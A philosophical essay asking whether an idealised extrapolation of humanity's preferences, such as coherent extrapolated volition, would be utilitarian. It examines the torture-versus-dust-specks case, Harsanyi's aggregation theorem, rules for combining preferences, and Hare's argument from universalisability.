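# Would an Idealised Extrapolation of Humanity's Preferences Be Utilitarian?

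## The question and the terms it needs

Several proposals in ethics and AI design define the right course of action by what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put forward in 2004 as a goal for a very capable AI. These proposals specify a procedure rather than a list of moral principles, so they leave open which moral theory the idealised people would hold. One candidate is utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by everyone's total welfare. Arguments over whether extrapolation would lead to utilitarianism often focus on one thought experiment, which compares fifty years of torture for one person with a speck of dust in the eye for each of an absurdly large number of people.

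### Extrapolated preferences

An extrapolated preference is what a person would want under stated ideal conditions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference entry on the proposal, gives an everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice. You open the refrigerator and find only lemonade, so you bring that, because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. You have corrected one belief in your model of your friend's mind and acted on what your friend would ask for with that belief corrected.

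Extrapolation corrects people's self-knowledge as well as supplying missing facts. Arbital also describes someone who wants green shoes outlawed and sincerely believes they want this out of goodness of heart. If shown a printout of their own emotions, this person would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would drop the idea. The real person might well protest at this correction, though nobody would protest at the one in the lemonade example.

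Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". An extrapolated wish is at short distance if you would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at medium distance if you would first need long education and argument, and at long distance if your present self could not understand it at all. If someone now thinks the torture answer is monstrous and would accept it only after years of argument, that answer is at least at medium distance for them.

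### The 2004 proposal

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) describes humanity's CEV, in what Yudkowsky calls poetic terms, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", if we "were more the people we wished we were" and if we "had grown up farther together". These are the idealisation conditions, the changes the extrapolation makes to people before working out what they would want.

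The lemonade case is an example of knowing more. In Yudkowsky's own example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, and he would ask for box B if he knew that. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. With another week to work out how to reach a banana, you might see a simple way where you had planned an elaborate one.

The third condition goes further because it revises people's desires to fit their ideals. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This step matters a great deal for which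 moral theory the extrapolation produces, because someone whose ideal is impartial benevolence would presumably revise their desires differently from someone whose ideal is never to sacrifice anyone.

CEV includes the condition of growing up together because people form their views in company. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions "alone in a padded cell". Arbital's short restatement of the conditions lists knowing everything the AI knows, thinking fast enough to consider all the arguments, and having full self-knowledge and better self-control, but it leaves out growing up together. Even the accounts most sympathetic to CEV therefore differ slightly in how they idealise people. The 2004 statement also specifies that a desire counts only if the person would want it to count.

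CEV must also combine the wishes of billions of people. It acts where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and where "our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated people, without strong disagreement from others, on a matter where their wishes are predictable and don't contradict themselves. Unlike in a majority vote, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

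Blocking an action also requires less agreement than starting one. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, an extrapolated instruction to torture somebody, for reasons living people could not comprehend, would need much more agreement than an extrapolated objection.

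The AI is supposed to hold back where agreement is missing. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips (the stock example of a worthless machine goal) but disagree for ever about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. So a CEV that produces no answer to some moral question has not necessarily malfunctioned.

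The 2004 wording doesn't mention welfare or sums. The rule for combining people's wishes takes their strength into account, which can look utilitarian, but this rule is separate from the moral theory that people prefer.

### Torture and dust specks

Yudkowsky posed the specks case in an October 2007 blog post. You must choose between two events, neither of which will happen to you. In one, one person is horribly tortured for fifty years, without hope or rest. In the other, 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye, just enough to notice.

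He also stipulated that the specks have no further effects. Some of his first readers inadvertently showed why this is needed: if even one in a hundred billion of those people is driving when the speck lands, and crashes, the number of deaths is immense. The stipulation also rules out less direct harms, such as a speck interrupting a train of thought that would have led to a cure for a disease. This leaves one very great harm to compare with a great many tiny ones. He also made sure that nobody dies in either case.

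The number uses a notation in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, which is 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high, which one works out from the top down.

A tower of three 3s gives the 7.6 trillion in the second line. A tower of four gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The tower in 3^^^3 has trillions more levels. Yudkowsky later explained that he had picked a number large enough to make calculation unnecessary. He wrote that if the thing multiplied by 3^^^3 is bad at all, the total is worse than anything that fits inside our physics.

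He withheld his own answer when he first posed the question because he expected people to find different answers obvious. They did, and they still disagree. In March 2026, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defended the utilitarian answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* against critics who treat the example as an embarrassment to the theory.

### What four moral theories imply

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on how good their outcomes are. Consequentialists disagree about what makes one outcome better than another, so consequentialism alone does not determine whether to choose the specks. For example, a consequentialist will choose them if they think that a world with one tortured person is worse than a world with any number of mild irritations.

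Utilitarianism is the consequentialist view that ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, counted equally, so small losses to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. Philosophers usually take it to imply choosing the torture over the specks. Suppose the torture reduces its victim's welfare by T units and a speck reduces its victim's by s. If N people get specks, their total loss is N × s, which is greater than T when N is greater than T/s. If the torture is a trillion trillion times as bad as a speck, anything above 10^24 people is enough, and 3^^^3 would be enough for any ratio that a person could write out in ordinary digits. The way to avoid this conclusion is to say that s is exactly zero, as some of Yudkowsky's readers did, but it is hard to justify giving no weight to a discomfort that a person notices and would rather avoid.

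Deontology is a family of views on which some acts, such as killing or torturing an innocent person for the benefit of others, are wrong even when they produce the better outcome. Deontologists usually refuse the torture. But Yudkowsky asked which event you would prefer, and a prohibition on torturing applies most directly to someone who would have to do it or order it. A deontologist could grant that the specks are the worse outcome and still hold that nobody may torture a person to prevent them. Some deontologists also allow exceptions to their prohibitions when enough is at stake, and they would have to explain why 3^^^3 specks is not enough.

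Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. In its usual form, each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and these objections cannot be added together. Contractualism therefore usually favours the specks over the torture, because the person facing fifty years of torture has an overwhelming objection to a principle that permits it, while each of the others would object only to a moment's irritation.

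So we can't tell which theory a person holds from a preference for the specks, because deontologists, contractualists and some consequentialists all share it. A preference for torture is more informative, because it is evidence that the person thinks small harms add up without limit. That belief is a large part of utilitarianism, though someone could hold it and reject the rest.

### An argument on LessWrong

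A short exchange on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, shows how easily people conflate these matters. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had criticised Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Karnofsky's first objection, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, was that any AI set to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous. In a thread about this objection, headed "Friendliness is dangerous", the discussion moved to a different worry, that many people hold values which others find horrifying and would keep those values however much they learned.

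One commenter feared that CEV would impose the majority's view on minorities. The commenter understood the institute's position to be that a Friendly AI facing the specks case would always make a choice and would choose torture, but stressed that this was only their understanding. The commenter added that this might be rational for humanity as a whole, but that the person to be tortured had no reason to support it.

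The respondent replied that this was an entirely separate issue. If extrapolating everyone produced a moral theory on which utility is additive, an AI acting on that theory would choose torture. But even someone confident that extrapolation will produce a result has no guarantee that the result will be utilitarian. The respondent suspected that extrapolating everyone in the United States would produce a deontological theory, perhaps one on which the AI would choose the specks.

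The respondent also claimed that Yudkowsky, at least, expects CEV to produce a utilitarian theory because he believes utilitarian theories are right. This is the respondent's account, not Yudkowsky's own statement, but it is somewhat plausible. Yudkowsky does think the specks are worse, and Arbital sets out a theory on which calling something right means, roughly, that an idealised version of yourself would want it. Anyone who accepts that theory and calls the torture answer right is already predicting the verdict of their own extrapolated self. However, the prediction covers only one person. Extending it to humanity requires the further premise that other people, once idealised, would agree, which is the point in dispute. The prediction would also carry no weight within CEV, which is supposed to take its answer from the extrapolated population and not from its designers' favourite theory.

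The guess about the United States has no more evidence behind it than the guess about Yudkowsky, but it illustrates that the answer may depend on whose preferences are extrapolated. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* objects that the choice of which minds to include is arbitrary (why only humans, and why only living ones?), so the output will be arbitrary too. A utilitarian would have little reason to worry about this if they were sure that every population would arrive at utilitarianism.

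### Three questions

The exchange conflates several questions, the first of which is whether extrapolation yields any theory at all. Idealised people might still disagree about everything that matters. A participant in the same thread expected this of all humanity, past and present, because there are, in the participant's view, no moral facts for everyone to converge on. If so, extrapolation would produce no theory, utilitarian or otherwise.

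If the extrapolation has a result, its content is a question of fact about human beings, or at least about counterfactual ones. Evidence on this question includes what people judge now and how their judgements change when they learn and reflect. The result could be a complete theory, or only a set of verdicts that people agree on but explain differently, such as a verdict against the torture. "Output theory" here covers either case.

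Whether the result must be utilitarian is a different kind of question, and a survey cannot show that it must. Even if everyone who ever reflected at length had become a utilitarian, that could still be an accident of upbringing or reading. To show that the result must be utilitarian, someone has to derive utilitarianism from the idealisation conditions themselves, such as full information and clear reasoning. A coherent description of a population that met all the conditions and still refused the torture would defeat such an argument, whether or not any such population has ever existed.

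## Adding up preferences is not the same as endorsing utilitarianism

A proposal like CEV needs a combination rule, which turns many people's extrapolated preferences into one verdict. Even if the rule adds up preferences, as a utilitarian might, the verdict may not be utilitarian, because it depends on what people want. If they care more about never torturing anyone than about total welfare, adding up their preferences can produce a ban on torture, which would make the resulting theory deontological.

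### Four rules and five people

Suppose five people still disagree after extrapolation about what a powerful AI should do in situations like the specks case. Three want it to impose the torture whenever the small harms this prevents are large enough in total (Permit). The other two want it never to torture anyone (Forbid). Suppose also that the three hold their view mildly, with a strength of 2 each, and the two hold theirs strongly, with a strength of 5 each. If no policy wins, the AI stays out of such cases.

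| Combination rule | How it works out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summing | 3 × 2 = 6 for Permit, 2 × 5 = 10 for Forbid | Forbid |
| Majority rule | Three votes to two | Permit |
| Veto | Each policy has at least one opponent | Neither, so the AI stays out |
| CEV's agreement rule | Permit meets strong opposition, Forbid only mild opposition | Permit fails, and the AI probably doesn't torture |

Summing is the most utilitarian of the four rules, but here it gives the deontological policy, while majority rule gives the utilitarian one. If the two objectors felt no more strongly than the others, the sum would favour Permit by 6 to 4.

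The last row includes "probably" because Yudkowsky gave no numbers for how much agreement is enough. Blocking takes less agreement than acting, so two strong, clear objections would most likely stop the torture. Stopping it would not mean adopting Forbid as a general principle, which three of the five mildly oppose.

Within two days of writing this rule down, Yudkowsky decided that it described a pleasant world to live in but might not belong in the initial procedure. He worried that people who must compromise on everything could hardly agree to stop compromising, so he wanted it to be possible to rewrite the procedure entirely after a strong enough win. Idealised people could then replace the designers' combination rule with one they preferred, which might or might not be a sum.

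### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for summing comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how people rank prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. Each individual has a ranking, and there is also a social ranking. He required all of these rankings to obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a standard version with four axioms:

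- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

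If a ranking obeys these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that the higher-ranked prospect always has the higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

Harsanyi also needed a condition to connect individuals with society. In its stronger form, this Pareto condition requires that a prospect which is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and that it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Under these assumptions social utility must have the form

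U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where each u is one person's utility, each a is that person's weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Harsanyi's original proof used a weaker condition, that society is indifferent whenever everyone is. This doesn't rule out negative weights, and he noted that excluding them takes a further postulate.

It may seem odd that addition comes out of assumptions that never mention it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where it comes from by dividing fruit between Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both like coconuts least. Suppose a coin toss gives them either the apple and the strawberry or two coconuts. Compare this with a toss that gives one of them the fruit they like and the other a coconut, with heads or tails deciding who is lucky. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry.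 Both are therefore indifferent, and by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good. If we set the social utility of two coconuts at zero, then

½ U(apple, strawberry) = ½ U(apple, coconut) + ½ U(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. An egalitarian might object that the second toss guarantees that one of them does worse than the other. The theorem excludes that concern because it is based only on each person's own prospects.

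Harsanyi also anticipated the use of extrapolated preferences. He suggested that readers who thought real consumers too irrational to defer to could instead use the preferences people would show under "ideal conditions", with perfect information, logic and care. He suggested the same for people who break the axioms because they love danger. So the theorem applies to an idealised population about as well as to a real one, provided the idealised people obey the axioms.

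The "social" ranking need not belong to a government or an AI either. Karni and Weymark (2024) treat it as a social observer's ranking, but note that it could be one individual's ethical preferences. Harsanyi distinguished ethical preferences from what he called subjective preferences. For example, a man may morally disapprove of an unequal distribution that benefits him, but still prefer it or even fight for it.

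On this interpretation the theorem bears on the output theory because it constrains idealised people's moral views, but it constrains only those who accept the Pareto condition for moral judgements. A deontologist who thinks an act can be wrong even when it improves everyone's prospects does not accept that condition, and the mathematics gives them no reason to.

### The weights

A sum that gives one person a weight of a thousand and everyone else a weight of one satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. He conceded that his postulates allow value judgements to influence the weights. Equal weights require a further principle of impartiality and some way of comparing one person's utility with another's.

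Preferences alone are not enough to make this comparison, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. Oesterheld (2018) points out in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* that doubling someone's utility function leaves their preferences unchanged but gives them more weight in the sum. The strengths of 2 and 5 in the five-person example are comparable only if this problem has already been solved.

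The LessWrong post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) argued that CEV runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem, by which no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy four plausible fairness conditions and always produce a consistent result. In the comments, Qiaochu_Yuan thought Harsanyi's theorem more relevant, and Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if one added up everyone's utility functions and ignored the scaling. gwern answered that this risks creating utility monsters, beings whose utilities are so large that they determine the result whatever anyone else wants. He added that people would have an incentive to become one, much as they do to stuff ballot boxes.

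Yudkowsky cited results by Stuart Armstrong suggesting that it is very hard to reach the Pareto frontier (the outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing) except by adding utilities in some sense. He said the big issue was the scaling factor, and he was not sure he accepted adding utilities morally. He imagined dividing the gains from a trade with an AI that wants only paperclips. If the AI gained a whole star's worth of paperclips for every small happy being he gained, he would want to refuse, even though he would gain from the trade. He considered using an auction instead, in which everybody has the same amount to spend, so that there are no utility monsters.

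Another option, relative utilitarianism, is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then add them. Karni and Weymark derive this method from their own axioms. It gives everyone the same size scale, but the result depends on which outcomes are included. If human extinction is included, the gap between the torture and the specks may be a small part of one person's scale and a large part of another's. If we remove extinction, both gaps widen by different amounts, and the verdict on the torture can change even though nobody's preferences have changed.

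### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi's utilities come from how people rank gambles. The economist Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that utilitarians add up welfare, but the theorem does not show that these utilities measure welfare.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection by supposing that a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, total welfare is still 10, but total utility is only about 3.2, so the sum of utilities is higher under equality. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

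The same curve also describes caution about risk. Someone whose utility is the square root of their welfare would refuse a gamble with an even chance of doubling that welfare or losing it all. One could complete Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism by claiming that such a gamble is always exactly as good for a person as keeping what they have, but this is hard to believe at first sight.

Harsanyi missed Sen's point. He accused Sen of a "camouflage operation" in which Sen would use these utilities to represent people's interests when choosing policies but refuse to call them welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, agrees that Harsanyi missed the point but thinks Sen's objection is weaker than Sen supposed. Before decision theory, she argues, words like "well-being" did not refer to one definite scale. People could say which of two lives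 went better, but their usage didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi picked one way of settling it, and there was no earlier, precise version of utilitarianism that he had failed to prove.

Others have defended Harsanyi more directly. Ng (1999) argues that the two kinds of utility are the same, apart from a zero point that doesn't matter when the population is fixed. Mongin (1994) proves a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of individual utilities, and argues that this version answers at least one of Sen's major objections but leaves several questions of interpretation open.

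Greaves's reply seems right about ordinary usage. It is less persuasive against someone who has a rival measure in mind, such as counting the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice, because they can reasonably object that Harsanyi's theorem is about something else.

This dispute makes little difference to the specks case, though. If the curve made the torture count a thousand times as much relative to a speck, outweighing it would take a thousand times as many specks, and 3^^^3 is still far more than enough. A prioritarian who adds up these curved values therefore also chooses the torture.

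### The specks case with moral preferences

The content of the preferences matters far more, and the theorem also leaves this open. Greaves interprets each person's ranking as an ordering of what is better for that person. Harsanyi and most of his commentators interpret it as what the person prefers, and people have preferences about strangers. Oesterheld defines utility over entire histories of the world, so anything that happens to anyone could affect it.

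The following numbers are all stipulated. A speck costs each of N people 0.000001, and the torture costs its victim 1,000,000. If we count only self-regarding preferences, the totals are:

- torture: −1,000,000
- specks: −0.000001N

The sum favours the torture once N exceeds 10^12, or a trillion.

Now let each of the N people also mind the torture, with a strength of 1. This makes the torture of a stranger a million times as bad, by their lights, as a speck in their own eye. That may sound like a lot, but anyone who would put up with a million specks over a lifetime to prevent the torture cares at least this much. The totals become:

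- torture: −N − 1,000,000
- specks: −0.000001N

The sum now favours the specks for every N. The usual argument for the torture is that N can be made as large as you like, but here every extra person who gets a speck also objects to the torture.

The objection need not be common. If a share p of the N people hold it, the torture totals −pN − 1,000,000, and the specks still have the higher total for every N when p is more than one in a million. If p is one in two million, the torture has the higher total once N exceeds two trillion.

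However, this assumes that none of the N people are utilitarians. Suppose that one in a million are, and that they mind each unit of anyone's loss as much as a unit of their own, while the rest object to the torture as before. Each of the 0.000001N utilitarians then minds the specks at 0.000001N, which adds 10^-12 × N² to the case against the specks. Each also minds the torture at 1,000,000, which adds N to the case against it. The torture now totals roughly −2N, but the total for the specks includes a term that grows with N², so the torture is again preferred once N passes about two trillion.

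So a tiny minority of utilitarians can outweigh nearly everyone else, as a kind of utility monster, because their concern grows with N and other people's does not. If we rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the utilitarians' concern could no longer grow without limit, and the result would depend on how many people held each view and how much of their scale it took up.

CEV extrapolates the people who are alive now, roughly eight billion of them. If each of them got a speck, the total on these numbers would be 8,000, far less than the torture's million. Nearly all of the 3^^^3 people in the thought experiment are outside this group, so their specks would count only if living people cared about them, and that concern is a moral preference. A CEV that ignored moral preferences would therefore have no reason to choose the torture.

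### Whether moral preferences should count

A utilitarian might reply that moral preferences should never have been counted. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for excluding them in his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. In one of his examples, people who don't swim want the town to build a pool because they admire athletes. If we count their preferences, the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin regarded this as double counting, and thought it undermined utilitarianism's claim to treat people as equals.

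Dworkin's argument would remove the objections of the N bystanders, since the victim's suffering is already in the sum. But some bystanders may be objecting to the use of a person in this way, rather than counting the victim's suffering again, and the victim's million does not include that objection. Dworkin also did not mean to leave the victim unprotected. He thought that we could not reliably separate external preferences from personal ones in politics, so individuals needed rights to protect them from the results.

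Harsanyi wanted a narrower filter. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", included in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards a sadist doesn't oblige anyone to help with the sadism. A wish that a stranger not be tortured isn't antisocial, so it would pass this filter.

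In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin defended cleaning up preferences before combining them. He argued that this needs no outside censor, because people often have wants that they would themselves prefer to leave out of a collective decision. CEV similarly counts a desire only if its owner would want it to count. This would remove spite that people are ashamed of, but it would presumably keep an objection to torture, because people who object to torture usually want their objection to count.

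The main objection to using a filter like Dworkin's here is that it assumes the answer. We want to know which moral theory idealised people would endorse, but if we first delete their moral views, only what each wants for themselves remains, and a sum of those wants will look utilitarian whatever the people believed. Harsanyi saw a related danger in replacing people's preferences with those they ought to have by some ethical standard. He allowed that one could do this, but warned that it would deprive his postulates of most of their individualistic meaning. Yudkowsky's proposal has no such filter, since he wrote that CEV also extrapolates any thoughts a person has about morality.

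But counting everything can also favour intolerance, by the same arithmetic. Suppose one man's religious practice is worth 1,000,000 to him, and each of N other people finds it mildly distasteful, a disvalue of 0.001. The sum favours banning the practice once N exceeds a billion. Anyone who relies on bystanders' preferences to protect the torture victim has to explain why such preferences should not also count against the worshipper.

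Idealisation may be part of the explanation. Much of people's distaste for others' practices might disappear, as the wish to outlaw green shoes would. Idealisation is a better filter for this purpose than Dworkin's because it tests whether a preference survives self-knowledge, whatever the preference is about. It might not remove every preference we would like removed.

### Consequentialising and lexical priority

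In the numerical example, the objection to torture had a strength of 1, as if a moral prohibition were one more consideration to weigh. To include a deontological view in a sum, we first have to write it as a ranking of outcomes, which philosophers call consequentialising. We do this by treating the act as part of the outcome. For example, we can rank every outcome in which someone tortures a person to spare others a speck below every outcome in which nobody does. Anyone who picks the highest-ranked outcome will then obey the prohibition.

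Some prohibitions need a different ranking for each person. A deontologist may refuse to torture one person even to stop five other torturers, and so ranks "I torture one person" below "others torture five". If the five potential torturers share this view, each of them ranks their own act of torture below five such acts by other people. A sum can include all of these rankings, provided that they satisfy the axioms. The combined preferences of a population of deontologists could therefore take the additive form that Harsanyi derived.

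Strict prohibitions, however, do not satisfy the axioms. Suppose someone gives avoiding torture lexical priority over avoiding specks, so that no number of specks outweighs any torture, and suppose they apply this to risks as well. Consider three outcomes: nothing happens, one person gets a speck, and one person is tortured. Continuity requires that some gamble between the first and the third is better than the speck, so there must be some chance of torture small enough to be worth running to avoid a speck. On the numbers above, any chance below one in a trillion would be small enough. The person with the strict prohibition refuses any chance above zero, which violates continuity.

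No finite utility can represent a preference like this, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Harsanyi, following the economist Jacob Marschak's version of the axioms, called continuity "almost trivial". If we included the preference anyway by setting the utility of torture at minus infinity, one person who held it would outweigh everyone else. If a second person felt just as absolutely about the specks, both options would total minus infinity and the sum couldn't rank them.

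A social ranking can have ordinary finite utilities and respect continuity while still treating the torture as worse than any number of specks. For example, the first speck could have a badness of ½, the second could add ¼, the third ⅛, and so on, so that any number of specks comes to less than 1, while the torture has a badness of 2. But this ranking conflicts with the Pareto condition, for the same reason that the fruit had to add up. If a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a speck or neither does, the expected badness is half of ¾, or ⅜. If the toss instead decides which one of them gets a speck, the badness is ½ for certain. Ann and Bob each face an even chance of a speck either way and are indifferent between the two tosses, yet the ranking treats the second as worse.

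## Arguments that ideally informed people would be utilitarians

Harsanyi's theorem takes people's moral views as given. Several philosophers have tried to show the stronger claim that anyone who knew enough and thought clearly would end up with utilitarian views. If one of their arguments succeeded, the rule for combining the extrapolated people's views would hardly matter, because those people would already agree.

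### Hare's derivation

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, made the most ambitious attempt in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He wanted to rely only on ordinary facts and the logic of moral words, without any appeal to moral intuition. His argument has four steps:

1. Moral judgements are prescriptions. If you sincerely judge that someone ought to do something, you want it done, and this wish overrides your others.
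2. Moral judgements are universal. If you judge that you ought to do something to another person, you must judge the same about every situation with the same general features. One of these is the situation in which you are in that person's place, with their body, character and desires.
3. If you fully know what you would prefer in that person's place, you now have an equally strong preference about what should happen to you there.
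4. Everyone's preferences are now also yours, so you settle conflicts between them as you settle conflicts among your own wishes, by weighing them.

In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) illustrates this with a lecturer who is at home when two students arrive at his department to see him. He wants to cycle in rather than drive, with a strength of 4. The students want him to drive because it's faster, with strengths of 3 and 2. By imagining himself as each student, the lecturer acquires both of their preferences. He then weighs his 4 for cycling against the combined 5 for driving and takes the car, as a utilitarian would tell him to.

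In the specks case, the same person would take on one enormous aversion to torture and 3^^^3 tiny aversions to specks, and would choose the torture.

### Knowing a preference and sharing it

Allan Gibbard named the third step Conditional Reflection. The principle covers only what a person wants for the case in which he is in the other person's position. A skilled torturer who knows exactly how much his victim wants him to stop, and carries on anyway, is therefore not a counterexample, since he may well be horrified at the thought of being the victim himself. The second step, universality, is needed to connect this horror with the person in front of him.

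Hare thought the principle followed from the meaning of "I", because when I call some person "I", I also side with that person's wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* tests this on Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo. Hare has to say that if I suppose I am Napoleon, I must give some weight to his winning in that case. The entry suggests it would be more sensible to talk about imagining being Napoleon, which might leave me ambivalent about the battle but wouldn't logically commit me to anything.

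Rabinowicz gives a more direct counterexample. I can know that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist without now wanting to cause pain in that case. Similarly, I can know that I would crave heroin if I were addicted without now wanting anyone to give it to me in that case. Rabinowicz concludes that the principle at least needs qualifying, and that it may be a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about meaning.

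Hare's argument would be weaker if it let people decline to take on preferences they now judge to be corrupt, because their present values would then help decide which preferences are added up. A deontologist could decline to take on anyone's wish to avoid a speck of dust in the eye when avoiding it requires someone else's torture.

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a restricted version of the argument. He thinks this version places important constraints on moral judgements and could form part of a larger case for utilitarianism, but does not establish utilitarian conclusions by itself.

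### Preferences that never conflict

Even if we grant Conditional Reflection in full, G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found another gap, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. The lecturer wants to cycle in the actual situation. He wants not to cycle in two imaginary situations, one in which he is John and one in which he is Mary. If he cycles to work today, he satisfies the first preference without frustrating the other two, because those situations aren't happening, so he has no conflicting preferences to weigh.

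Hare's answer, as Rabinowicz reads him, was to appeal to universality, which requires the lecturer to find one prescription for all three situations. He takes his preference from one situation and checks whether it is strong enough to prevail in the others. This would give the utilitarian result if John were the only student, but it doesn't with two students. The wish to cycle outweighs John's preference by 4 to 3 and Mary's by 4 to 2, and the students' preferences are never added together, so the lecturer cycles.

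This failure matters a great deal in the specks case. The victim's aversion to the torture is stronger than any one person's aversion to a speck, so it would prevail in each of the 3^^^3 other positions. Hare's own procedure would therefore reject the torture, no matter how many people got specks.

Persson suggested that the lecturer should pretend not to know which of the three situations is real and treat them as equally likely, a device Harsanyi had used earlier. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he drives. Hare didn't want pretence in his account, and Persson himself noted the tension with Hare's demand that people use all the relevant information. The pretence is even stranger in a theory about extrapolated people, because it makes them impartial by taking knowledge away when they are supposed to know more than we do.

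Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried another repair. They write the lecturer's preferences as a list, (+4, −3, −2), and look for a uniform list (x, x, x) that changes them as little as possible. If we measure the change by ordinary Euclidean distance, we need the x that minimises

(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²

This is always the average, here −1/3, which gives the utilitarian answer again. But there are other ways to measure distance that also treat everyone's position alike, and they give other answers. Suppose, as before, that the torture costs its victim 1,000,000 and a speck costs each of N people 0.000001. The verdict on torturing one person to spare the N people their specks is then as follows:

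- Euclidean distance selects the average, which favours the torture once N exceeds a trillion.
- City-block distance, which adds up the differences without squaring them, selects the middle value. It favours the torture as soon as N is 2.
- A measure that looks only at the largest difference selects the midpoint between the two extremes, about −500,000. It rejects the torture for every N.

So an impartial and consistent person could arrive at any of these verdicts. Rabinowicz also found it puzzling that the Euclidean measure should be the utilitarian one, and wrote that he wished he knew the answer. That measure gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness, but utilitarians don't care how fairly satisfaction is distributed.

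Daniel Elstein proposed the repair closest to Hare's original idea. The lecturer extends all three preferences to all three situations at once, treating each as one reason among others. He then has conflicting reasons in every situation, and balancing them gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Rabinowicz describes this balancing as unproblematic, but it seems to me the most contentious step for the specks case, because people who refuse the torture typically deny that different people's reasons add up by strength.

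### The fanatic

Hare had used a simpler test in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). An encyclopedia entry, *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, applies it to Captain Bligh, who thinks he ought to have a sailor, Burkitt, flogged. Universality commits Bligh to wanting to be flogged if he is ever in Burkitt's position. He can't accept this unless he is what Hare called a fanatic, someone who would rather see the disobedient flogged than escape a flogging himself.

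*Toleration and Fanaticism* (Hare 1963), a chapter of that book, sets out a liberal's case against a fascist who tramples on other people's interests in pursuit of an ideal. At the time, Hare accepted that a sufficiently committed fanatic could escape the argument.

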